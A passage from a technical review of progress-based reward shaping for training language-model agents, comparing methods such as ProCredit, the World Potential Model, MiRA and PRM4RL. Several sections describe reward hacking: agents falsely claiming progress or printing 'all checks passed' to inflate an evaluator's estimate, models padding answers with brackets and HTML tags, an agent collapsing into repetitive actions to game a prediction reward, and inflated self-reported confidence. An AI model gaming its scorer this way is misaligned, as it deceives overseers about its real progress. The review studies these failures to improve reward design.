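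ProCredit's turn-level return therefore favours the same actions on average as a whole-rollout score that includes final progress, so subtracting λΦₜ₋₁ can only help by reducing noise. Suppose two agents reach turn 31 of the database job, one with three stages complete and the other with one. Under the whole-rollout score, the first agent's next command gets credit for two extra stages that were complete before it ran. This unearned credit averages out over many rollouts, but a group of eight is too small for that. The subtraction removes it immediately. However, the subtraction adds noise if rollouts with high potential at a given turn tend to end with lower scores than those with low potential.

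Scoring only whole rollouts can slow training by adding noise. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) study turns whose actions do not affect the outcome, such as choosing between two equivalent ways to run a test. A whole-rollout score produces updates as large for these turns as for the important ones. The updates for irrelevant turns average to zero, but each adds noise. Pernot and Retault show that if only a fraction ρ of turns matters, perfect turn-level credit improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ. In a toy environment where one turn in 51 mattered, the ratio was 17 times higher than with whole-rollout credit, and training with estimated turn values took about half as many steps. When every turn mattered, the two methods needed about the same number of steps.

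Those experiments used a small model in an artificial maze of doors. Perfect credit requires knowing the expected return from every state, but ProCredit subtracts only the progress already made. The turn that reads the alarm list in attempt C still gets an advantage of 1.962, although it may have been routine. ProCredit will therefore probably capture only part of the possible gain.

*RTPO* (2026) argues that comparing turns from rollouts that have reached different states can reverse the direction of an update. This can happen in a single small batch, but on average the returns of other rollouts are a valid baseline whatever states they visited, because they do not depend on the action in question. The second variant in the table above, which compares only turns at the same set of passed checks, did worse than ProCredit at every size. Ma and colleagues note that its comparison groups had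 a median of only 6.6 turns, and that two databases can pass the same checks but need different next steps.

The token variant breaks the baseline rule because the amount it subtracts depends on the token itself. For token k of a turn with n tokens, it subtracts k/n of the turn's progress reward, so the last token of a successful command gets no credit for the progress the command made. This changes the average direction of the update. The variant did clearly worse at the smallest size, though not at the largest.

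### What clipping and normalisation change

The baseline argument about the average update assumes that the policy being trained is still the one that produced the rollouts. In practice, training often makes several updates from one batch, and the policy changes after the first. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that the baseline then affects the average update. A positive baseline pushes the policy away from the one that produced the data, and a negative baseline pulls it back. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) finds that, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, shifting the baseline can make training more cautious about behaviour that the data rarely covers.

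Clipping adds a second exception. ProCredit uses the standard clipped objective with a range of 0.2. A positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 20% above its value at sampling, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it is more than 20% below. Subtracting earlier progress can change the advantage's sign, and therefore which limit applies. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling because no probability has changed yet.

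The mean that ProCredit subtracts is also an imperfect baseline, because it includes the rollout's own turns. With eight rollouts of similar length, the correction for this is about one-eighth. The mean also gives longer rollouts more weight, because it is taken over turns. If one attempt succeeds in 10 turns with a return-to-go of 1 at every turn, and seven fail after 50 turns with 0, the mean over turns is 0.028, while the mean over rollouts is 0.125. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a related problem in training on mathematics with outcome rewards. Failed attempts tended to contain more retries, and averaging the objective over tokens, as ProCredit also does, gave these long attempts more weight. This weighting turned the overall credit for using tools from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

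*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for pass/fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective from the success rate to a function of it that gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest tasks. With partial credit, dividing can even change the average direction of the update, as *GradAlign* (2026) shows with a three-action example. In a group of two, it leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so a tiny gain in progress counts as much as a complete success.

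ProCredit divides its whole-rollout term but not its turn term. Adding the turn term therefore subtracts earlier progress and also adds a second copy of the score at its original scale. Comparing ProCredit with final progress alone can't separate these two effects. The variant that compares turns at the same set of passed checks also adds an undivided term, and it did no better overall than final progress alone, so the extra term is probably not enough by itself to improve results. A cleaner control would add the undivided whole-rollout score to every turn without subtracting earlier progress. If ProCredit still did better than this control, the likely reason would be less noisy credit for single turns.

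## When a model estimates the progress

Some tasks, such as planning a trip on the web or writing a literature review, have no known distance to the goal and no reference answer to measure progress against. For these tasks, a model has to supply the potential Φ by estimating progress from what the agent has done. If the terminal potential is zero, a bad estimate only slows learning, as in Müller and Kudenko's experiments with image comparisons. Recent designs for language model agents keep a nonzero terminal potential, so the estimator's errors can change what the agent learns to do.

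### A frozen model and a list of milestones

It is hard to tell whether a half-finished task is 40% or 60% complete, but easier to tell which of two attempts got further. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds a potential from such comparisons, using an off-the-shelf language model without changing its weights.

Before training starts, a model reads the task description and one successful run by an expert. It writes between four and ten intermediate milestones and gives each a value between 0 and 1. For one household task, seeing the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and reaching the sink with it 0.40. During training, the frozen model reads the agent's history after each action, without the expert's run, and picks the milestone that matches the agent's progress so far. The value of that milestone is Φ. Because the model does not see the expert's run at this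 stage, it can credit an agent that reaches a milestone another way.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Given two histories from the same task, the models picked the more advanced one 92.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They placed a single history on the correct milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the ALFWorld test left out pairs whose remaining distance differed by 12% or less of the original plan. A single useful action often changes the distance by less than that.

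Training uses the milestone placements. The evaluator chosen for training placed 87% of ALFWorld histories correctly but only 70% of ScienceWorld ones, so some changes in Φ come from the evaluator's mistakes and not from the agent's actions. The reward for each step has the standard form,

r = outcome reward + γΦ(new context) − Φ(old context),

but the return discounts later rewards by an extra factor ρ:

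Gₜ = rₜ + (γρ)rₜ₊₁ + (γρ)²rₜ₊₂ + …

With ρ = 1, the intermediate potentials would cancel. Zhao and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, so the potential k steps later keeps a weight of γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹. They do this to favour rollouts that make progress early and keep it, and they acknowledge that it gives up policy invariance. The effect is a stronger version of the discount mismatch described earlier. If an action raises Φ from 0 to 0.25 and the agent loses that gain 20 steps later, the action still gets a credit of about 0.15, whereas with ρ = 1 it would get zero.

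The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Agent | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, with Φ | ScienceWorld, GRPO | ScienceWorld, with Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The new method beat GRPO in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may not come from the progress estimates, because the new method also gave each action its own credit, whereas GRPO gave all actions in a rollout the same credit. A run with the same returns but with the potential Φ set to zero would show how much the estimates contributed. The method also needs a 32-billion-parameter evaluator and an expert run for every training task. With 128 rollouts of up to 30 actions, each update can require more than 3,800 evaluations.

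### A critic trained on successful rollouts

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents MiRA, a method that trains a separate network to estimate the progress of agents that operate websites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first splits each task into subgoals. To open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, for example, the agent has to log in, find the list, review it and open the item. Gemini then checks recorded rollouts to see when the agent completed each subgoal.

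Those checks give a label only at a few moments, so MiRA fills in the rest by interpolation. If the agent completed subgoal j at turn tⱼ and the next one at turn tⱼ₊₁, the label at a turn t in between is

p(t) = [j + (t − tⱼ)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)] / K,

where K is the number of subgoals. Suppose there are three subgoals, which the agent completes at turns 2, 4 and 6 of a nine-turn rollout. The labels are 0.17 at turn 1 and 0.5 at turn 3. MiRA stretches the last subgoal to the end of the rollout, so the label at turn 7 is 0.87. A 12-billion-parameter model, the *potential critic* P, learns to predict these labels from the agent's past actions and the current page, and keeps learning as the agent improves. The reward is then

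r′ = outcome reward + α[P(new state) − P(old state)],

where α is the weight on progress, λ in the notation used so far.

The labels come only from successful rollouts. This prevents MiRA from rewarding subgoals that the agent reached on the way to a failure, but it also means the labels rise with time. If the agent opened three irrelevant pages between two subgoals and still succeeded, the label rose at each page. The critic can average out such detours only if they differ between rollouts.

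A second critic, V, predicts the chance of final success and learns from outcomes alone. Wang and colleagues argue that this separation keeps the progress reward from biasing the agent. The formula for the advantage suggests otherwise. Part of it is the one-step estimate

r′ + γV(new state) − V(old state).

V does not account for progress, so an action that raises P keeps its bonus in this estimate even if the next action undoes the gain. If V predicted the shaped return instead, it would be lower by αP in each state, and the progress terms would cancel when the discounts match. Leaving progress out of V therefore gives the potential more influence. Wang and colleagues say elsewhere that they follow practical variants of shaping that relax the guarantee.

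In tests on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, the MiRA agent completed 43.0%. It started from about 31% after imitation training, and without the potential critic it levelled off at about 35%. Removing only the critic shows its effect more clearly than comparing MiRA with another method would. The agent got stuck in a loop in about 21% of rollouts, down from 33% after imitation training, but it stopped with a wrong answer more often, in about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw similar increases in wrong answers in other trained agents. They partly blame the model that judged success, which often checked whether the agent had reached the right page without checking its answer.

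### A progress function written as code

A language model can also write the potential once, as a program, and take no further part in training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRM4RL, which uses this approach for simulated robot arms. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and the variables the simulator exposes. It writes a list of subtasks, a function that determines the current subtask, and a function that measures progress within it. The potential is the number of completed subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one. The reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a bonus for success.

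Running the program costs almost nothing, and a designer can read it before training. Zhang and colleagues print an example for picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, and it has several errors:

- While the gripper approaches the object, the code divides two distances that are equal until the object moves, so progress stays at zero.
- During the grasp, the code measures the height of the gripper instead of the object, so raising an empty gripper counts as progress.
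- Once the object is off the table, the code divides the remaining distance by how far the object has moved, not by the starting distance. An object that has moved 1 centimetre and is 30 centimetres from the goal gets a potential of −27.
- When the object arrives, the potential drops to 1, though it can be close to 3 just before.

Despite the risk of such errors, the trained agents reached nearly 100% success on two tasks where the comparison methods stayed below 15%. The form of the reward may explain part of this. Training episodes lasted 500 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the final potential is weighted by only 0.007 in the return from the start. Leaving it above zero therefore changes little, and a bad potential mostly affects how fast the agent learns.

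Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on the level of Φ instead of its change. The success rate rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The printed function could explain this, because an agent that has carried the object 30 centimetres and holds it 8 centimetres short of the goal earns about 2.7 per step, but only 1 per step after delivering it.

Code of this kind needs a simulator that reports positions as numbers. For a web page or a draft report, a program would usually have to call another model to interpret the text.

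### Progress made and chance of success

These estimators measure what the agent has already achieved. A value function, such as MiRA's second critic, predicts whether the agent will succeed from its current state. The two can differ, as when a database agent has completed three of the four stages but has no chance of success because it has used up its budget.

A measure of past progress overrates dead ends like this one and can underrate unusual routes. Wang and colleagues found that 40% of successful rollouts succeeded without completing every subgoal on Gemini's list, while about a fifth of the rollouts that did complete every subgoal still failed. The fraction of subgoals completed was still informative, since a randomly chosen success had a higher fraction than a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

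A predicted chance of success accounts for dead ends and alternative routes, but it depends on which agent is acting. If the current agent never finishes the fourth stage, an accurate prediction is zero whether it has completed one stage or three, so the prediction gives no guidance on the tasks that most need a progress reward. The prediction for a given state also has to change as the agent improves, while the count of completed stages stays the same. The value under an optimal policy would not depend on the current agent, but nobody has rollouts from such a policy to learn it from.

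Some designs, such as *AgentPRM* (2025), train a model to score each step for both its promise, meaning the likelihood of success, and its progress relative to the previous step. In AgentPRM, removing the progress term made agents perform worse.

The tests of the World Potential Model provide little evidence about cases where the progress already made and the steps remaining would rank states differently. The ALFWorld labels come from the number of steps left in an expert's plan. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand and found that this ordering always matched the progress already made. That is unsurprising in household tasks, where almost any mistake can be undone. The two measures may disagree when an agent can make an irreversible mistake, such as deleting its only backup.

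### When the agent can influence the estimate

Suppose the database agent writes that it has removed the duplicate records when it has only loaded the files. A program that reads the files leaves Φ at 0.25, but a model that reads the agent's account may raise Φ to 0.5 although nothing in the database has changed. The World Potential Model's evaluator could make this mistake because the history it reads can include the agent's reasoning as well as the environment's responses. It is instructed not to credit progress that the agent has not made, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it on misleading histories.

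Zhao and colleagues set the final potential to 1 after a success and keep the evaluator's last estimate after a failure. A false claim can therefore raise a failed attempt's score, and training can reinforce such claims.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the evaluator only partly helps. An agent can run a command that prints "all checks passed", which the evaluator then sees as computer output. A robot scored from camera images could hold its gripper between the camera and an object so that the robot appears to have grasped the object.

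Language models in training have learned to influence the models that score them. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small model scored answers to school mathematics problems. The model in training learned to add excessive brackets and HTML tags, which raised its score even though the scoring model was given the correct answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write the same critique over and over, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. In both cases the model in training exploited its scorer through text alone, though neither case involved a progress potential for an agent.

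### The dark room

Yu Wang's experiments, introduced earlier for how GRPO cancels λ, are the most detailed study of an agent controlling its own potential. Before each action in ALFWorld, the agent had to predict where it would be, whether it would see any objects and what state a container would be in. A program, rather than a fallible judge, compared the prediction with the next observation and scored its accuracy Φ from 0 to 1. The reward was λ times the change in accuracy since the previous step. These rewards add up to at most λ over a rollout. λ was 0.1, while the reward for completing the task was 10.

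The potential therefore carried real information, and its total effect on the return looked negligible. Wang trained models of three sizes and tested each on 140 games. The table gives the percentage of games each model completed.

| Model | Without the prediction reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| 4B | 42.9 | 0.7 |
| 8B | 45.0 | 0.0 |

The agents had learned to make the world predictable. In replays of the smallest model, the collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. Its predictions were almost always right. It also made fewer invalid moves, so a designer tracking only those would have seen an improvement. Wang names the paper after the dark room problem, a puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise does not simply sit in a dark room.

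Rewarding the change in accuracy did not prevent this. Wang points out that the invariance theorem does not apply, because the potential scores the agent's own predictions. Training made the problem worse by scoring each step on its own prediction reward, without subtracting later losses. The previous accuracy served only as a baseline, so on average the agent was rewarded for the level of its accuracy. The easiest way to keep that level high was to repeat an action with a known result. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then amplified this reward, as described earlier.

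To separate the agent's influence from the effect of the normalisation, Wang replaced the accuracy with random numbers that varied as much from step to step but that the agent could not affect. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the rate without any extra reward, but the agent did not collapse. In the collapsed runs, the agent had found behaviour that reliably raised the score. Once it had settled into that behaviour, success stayed at zero for 50 more training steps even after the division by the standard deviation was removed.

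Another of Wang's runs rewarded the agent's own statement of confidence. The agent learned almost immediately to report high confidence, and because it did so in every rollout, the reports soon stopped making a difference to training. Success ended at 38.6%, compared with 42.9% for the matching run without this reward. An agent rewarded for reporting its own progress would have the same incentive to report high values.

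Zhao and colleagues also trained on ALFWorld and divided by a standard deviation within each group, yet their agents improved. Their potential rose when the agent found or moved the right object, and their returns counted later losses, though at a discount. The studies differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a model-based potential is safest when doing the task is the easiest way to raise it.

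### Step rewards that favour wrong answers

A related problem arises when a model, called a *process reward model*, scores each line of a written argument. Designers often add these scores to a reward for the correct final answer. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examined what this sum would reward, using the VersaPRM dataset of about 84,000 written solutions to 5,750 exam questions. Each line is labeled +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor.

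The labels are summed, so a long solution with many plausible lines can outscore a short correct one. Forbes and colleagues added 1 for a correct answer and found the highest-scoring solutions to each question. Top-ranked solutions made up 10.6% of the dataset (3.2% wrong and 7.4% right), so about 30% of them were wrong. Another 44.8% of the dataset was right answers that did not rank top, though some of these may have ranked below only other right answers.

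Forbes and colleagues adapt two existing methods to correct the step rewards. The first, *generalized reward matching* (GRM), subtracts the solution's average step reward from each step:

corrected reward = step reward − average step reward in that solution.

The corrected rewards add up to zero, so only the final answer affects the total. The second, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), changes a step reward only when it would let a wrong answer score at least as high as a right one. Let I be a solution's total step reward, and I* the highest total that a best policy obtains, or zero if that is negative. ADOPS raises I to at least I* if the answer is right and lowers it to at most I* + 1 − ε if the answer is wrong, where ε is a small positive number. With the bonus of 1 for being right, every right answer scores at least I* + 1, just above the limit for wrong ones.

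The example below applies this to four solutions to one question, treating each as a single step, with I* = 3 and ε = 0.01.

| Solution | Step total | Original score | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, three good lines | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Right, two good lines and one poor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong, six good lines | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3.99 |
| Wrong, two good lines and two poor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

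Both corrections removed every misranking in the dataset, as their formulas guarantee. Forbes and colleagues analysed stored solutions without training a model. Their analysis shows that the original sum gives an incentive to write wrong answers with good-looking steps, but it doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to do so or whether the corrected rewards would help it learn.

GRM assumes a discount factor of 1 and needs the complete solution to compute the average. If training uses whole-solution totals, the corrected step rewards add nothing to the outcome reward. If it uses the return-to-go, the guarantee can fail, because the average also depends on lines the model has not yet written. Suppose a model has written two good lines (+1 each) and can finish with either a right answer that the scorer labels poor (−1) or a wrong answer that it labels good (+1). For the right answer, the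 average is 1/3, so the last line gets −1 − 1/3 + 1 = −0.33. For the wrong answer, the average is 1, so the last line gets 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The return-to-go for the last line therefore favours the wrong answer, even though the right answer has the higher total, 1 to 0.

ADOPS leaves some differences between wrong answers, as the last two rows of the table show. This can provide a signal when every attempt fails, but that signal again rewards steps that look good. The method also needs to know I*, which in training would have to come from solutions the model happened to sample. Forbes and colleagues' version also relies on the next state being the text so far plus the new line, which is true of written solutions. On a live website, the same click can lead to different pages, so the best total recorded from a state may have been luck.

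## What progress rewards have gained over outcome rewards

A progress reward takes effort to build and can distort what the agent learns, so it is worth using only if it trains a better agent than an outcome reward would, or an equally good one with fewer resources. Few experiments compare the two rewards directly. Most published gains are measured against the same model before training, so they mix the effect of the reward with the effects of everything else that training changed.

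### Training on TEV

TEV, which Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses unusually long tasks. A commercial model takes a median of 12.4 minutes per rollout, about six times as long as in the slowest earlier training set they measured. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 264 of the smallest tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model on all 1,170 environments, which cover seven areas from data engineering to quantum computing. Each training step used eight tasks, with 24 rollouts per task.

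They tested the models on the computing and mathematics tasks of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks written by experts, and on three versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the share of tasks fully solved on a single attempt and within five attempts.

| Test | Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
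| Agents' Last Exam (18 tasks) | 9B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| | 27B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (22 tasks) | 27B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (18 tasks) | 27B | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 9B | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | 27B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Every figure rose, including those on Terminal-Bench, which the training tasks did not target. On Agents' Last Exam, the number of tasks the 27B model solved within five attempts rose from three to five, matching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But those two models are much more reliable, with a single-attempt success rate of 0.28, compared with 0.16 for the 27B model. All 18 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are among the 22 in version 3.0, so the two newer versions of the benchmark are not independent tests.

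Hu and colleagues applied the same method to a much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Its success rate with one attempt rose from 0.20 to 0.27 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from 0.29 to 0.37 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. With five attempts, its success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.55 on 3.0 but did not rise on 4.0. They conclude that training mostly made this model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

### Separating the reward from the data

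To isolate the effect of the reward, Hu and colleagues trained the 9B model on the same tasks with different rewards and tested it on Agents' Last Exam. The mean score includes partial credit from the exam's own graders.

| Training | GPU-hours per step | Mean score | Mean of best scores in five attempts | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Outcome reward | 16.7 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
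| Change in Φ, compared with the same turn of other rollouts | 9.0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Change in Φ, compared across whole rollouts | 10.9 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Level of Φ | 9.7 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

With 18 tasks, the solve rates of 0.11 and 0.06 correspond to two solved tasks and one. The 0.04 gain in mean score is also fragile, because it totals only 0.72 points across the 18 tasks, which a large improvement on one task could account for, and each row comes from a single training run. It is somewhat reassuring that all three progress rewards scored 0.28 or 0.29, while the outcome reward left the model's mean score unchanged.

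The reduction in computing time is better supported, because it is based on thousands of rollouts and has a simple cause. Training discarded every group whose rewards were all equal and sampled replacements until it had eight usable groups, and many more groups were unusable with an outcome reward. The progress reward cut computing time per step by 46%. The version that compares whole rollouts, as the outcome-only run did, cut it by 35%, which is the fairer estimate of the progress signal's own effect.

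Crediting each turn with the level of the potential Φ after it matched the best mean score, but more rollouts ran out of context (the text a model can hold at once) before submitting. Under this scheme, the agent earned credit for waiting near the goal, and the reward for submitting never reached earlier turns.

Training on these tasks with an outcome reward gave no measurable improvement at this size. Hu and colleagues also used outcome rewards with two kinds of task that took less work to make. In one, GPT-5.6 wrote the verifier after seeing only the files available to the agent. In the other, it wrote the whole task, beginning with the instructions. The mean scores were 0.24 and 0.23, too close to the original tasks' 0.25 to rank the three sets. But these runs don't show that the data is unimportant, because the progress reward needs tasks with known intermediate results. A fuller comparison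 would also have tried a progress reward on the tasks that GPT-5.6 wrote.

These comparisons cover only the 9B model. The larger gains at 27B could come from the progress reward, the larger and harder set of tasks, or both.

### How the gain changes with task length

Fu and colleagues, who reward an agent for each intermediate result it shares with a reference solution, published the most direct evidence on task length in September 2026. They start with a calculation. As in the chain of steps described earlier, an agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p succeeds with probability q = pⁿ. The average update from one rollout is proportional to q, while its random variation is proportional to √q, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

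q/√q = √q = pⁿᐟ².

The number of rollouts needed for a given precision grows as 1/pⁿ, the inverse square of this ratio. At p = 0.9, going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the number of rollouts by 68. If the reward is instead the fraction of steps completed, credited to the whole rollout, the ratio falls only as 1/√n, and the same change multiplies the number of rollouts by five. If each step is credited to its own turn, the ratio stays roughly constant when every step depends on the last, and improves with length when the steps are independent.

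They confirmed the trend on two artificial tasks, a series of separate arithmetic puzzles and a chain of operations on a matrix. In both, turn-level progress rewards outperformed outcome rewards by a wider margin as the number of steps grew. They also ran a harder test with GSM-Infinite, which generates math word problems of adjustable length. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 million tokens at each length and used a Gemini model to judge which intermediate results the trained model had reached.

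| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Progress, credited to the whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, credited to segments | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Progress rewards let an agent learn longer problems on a given budget, but only up to a limit. At the shortest length, the outcome reward worked well and slightly beat segment-level progress. At n = 16, the outcome reward barely improved the model, while segment-level progress added 36 points. At n = 24, a progress reward helped only when training credited it to segments, in line with Ma and colleagues' finding that final progress alone was not enough. The lead of segment-level progress over the outcome reward shrank from 33 points at n = 16 to 10 at n = 24, where even the best model failed four problems in five.

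More frequent rewards alone don't explain the gain. Fu and colleagues also tried rewarding each segment for being logically sound, which a model can achieve without getting nearer to the answer. This reward was just as frequent, but training with it reached only 32.9% at n = 8, less than half the result with the outcome reward, and did no better than the outcome reward at the longer lengths.

Results on ordinary competition mathematics were mixed. Progress rewards scored 5.5 points higher than GRPO with outcome rewards on the training problems and about 2 points higher on held-out problems from the same source. They scored 2.5 points higher on HMMT 2025 but 2.5 points lower on AIME 2025.

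Progress rewards were more useful on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts, each limited to 8,000 tokens. There they outperformed both outcome rewards and a method that gives the model the beginning of a solution. When Fu and colleagues tested with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model trained with a limit of 4,000 did better than the one trained with 8,000. Success was barely possible when training with 8,000 tokens, and the model learned to guess an answer early to fit within the limit. With 4,000 it never succeeded, so all its reward came from intermediate results and training did not encourage it to rush.

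### When an outcome reward already works

The gain nearly disappears in a study from March 2026. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models on TravelPlanner, where an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against common-sense rules and the user's requirements. They compared four rewards, all given at the end of the rollout:

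- The outcome reward gives 1 if every check passes.
- The semi-sparse reward adds a point for passing all the common-sense checks and another for meeting all the user's requirements.
- The dense reward also adds the fraction of checks passed in each of those two categories.
- The staged reward starts as the dense reward and changes to the outcome reward during training.

The models first learned to imitate 1,198 successful rollouts. The table gives success rates on 1,000 travel tasks, then the same models' average accuracy on seven question-answering tests in which they could search Wikipedia.

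| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Outcome | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

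Wu and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards alone are suboptimal, because another reward came first at every size. But the winner beat the outcome reward by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points, and with 1,000 test tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If all four rewards were equally good, there would still be a 42% chance that the outcome reward would not come first at any of the three sizes. The more convincing result is that the outcome reward multiplied the success rate by three to five without any partial credit.

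Other choices mattered more than the reward. With the staged reward, the 3B model reached 49.9% success after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% after training on hard ones alone. Replacing GRPO with *DAPO* raised success from 30.1% to 36.9% at 1.5B under the semi-sparse reward, but lowered it from 62.8% to 58.4% at 7B under the dense reward.

In the 7B model, the dense reward also reduced question-answering accuracy outside travel planning, from 41.9% to 36.7%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the details of TravelPlanner. This can't be the whole explanation, since the outcome reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%, and the dense reward transferred better than the outcome reward in the 1.5B model. Only the semi-sparse reward transferred better than the outcome reward at every model size.

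Dense rewards have also done worse on the task they were meant to improve. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding models only for passing every test of a programming problem with rewarding them for the fraction of tests passed, using four combinations of model and training algorithm. The fractional reward sped up early learning in their main setup, but final single-attempt results were nearly equal in three combinations and worse in the fourth, at 44.2% against 46.4%. With 16 attempts per problem, the fractional reward scored lower in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Using it only for the first third of training gave no clear advantage either.

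The fraction of tests passed varied within groups, so the problem was the direction of the updates. For example, a slow brute-force program can pass most tests without being close to a correct solution. Li and colleagues found that updates from partly correct programs often pointed in different directions and cancelled out. The outcome reward also had plenty of successes to learn from. In the main setup, models trained with either reward solved about 77% of the training problems at least once. These tasks were single programs rather than long tasks, but an agent whose potential counts passing tests could have the same problem.

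The worst result remains that of Wang's reward for accurate predictions, which reduced success on household tasks to almost zero. Wang also tested the reward on WebShop, a simulated online shop. No version of it measurably beat a matching run without the reward in either environment.

### Where a progress reward is worth building

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved one AIME problem before reinforcement learning began. They prepared three versions of the model: one unchanged, one trained on the correct solution, and one trained to avoid it. They then compared an outcome reward to one that gave partial credit for five intermediate results.

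| Starting model | Before | Outcome reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Partial credit helped greatly when success was rare but hardly at all when it was common. When the model had been steered away from the solution, its average reward rose to about 0.6 without a single correct answer. The model was trained and tested on the same problem, so the experiment shows that partial credit can help a model find a solution, but not that it teaches a general skill.

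In a second experiment, the models had to produce an exact film quotation, with partial credit based on the number of edits needed to correct their output. This reward raised one model's success rate from 0.5% to nearly 50%, while the outcome reward raised it to 10%. For a version that started at 14%, the outcome reward reached 98.7% and the edit-distance reward did worse. Clay and colleagues suggest that the edit-distance reward gave too little extra credit for getting the quotation exactly right.

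Small navigation tasks show a similar pattern. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) used a language model to write extra rewards for agents in grid worlds. In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, the extra rewards raised the success rate from 2.3% to 58.3%. In a task where it must cross a strip of lava, they lowered the rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, and several rounds of revision brought it back up only to 54.4%. In a harder task where the agent must move an obstacle, the success rate never exceeded 0.8% with any reward.

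The benefit of a progress reward therefore depends mainly on how many groups contain no success. Larger models usually have fewer such groups, which would explain ProCredit's shrinking lead. But a low average success rate doesn't always mean a progress reward is needed. The smallest TravelPlanner model started at 6.9%, yet an outcome reward was enough, probably because the model succeeded on some easier requests and learned skills from them that helped with the rest. If a designer can add easier tasks of the same kind, that is worth trying before using a progress reward.

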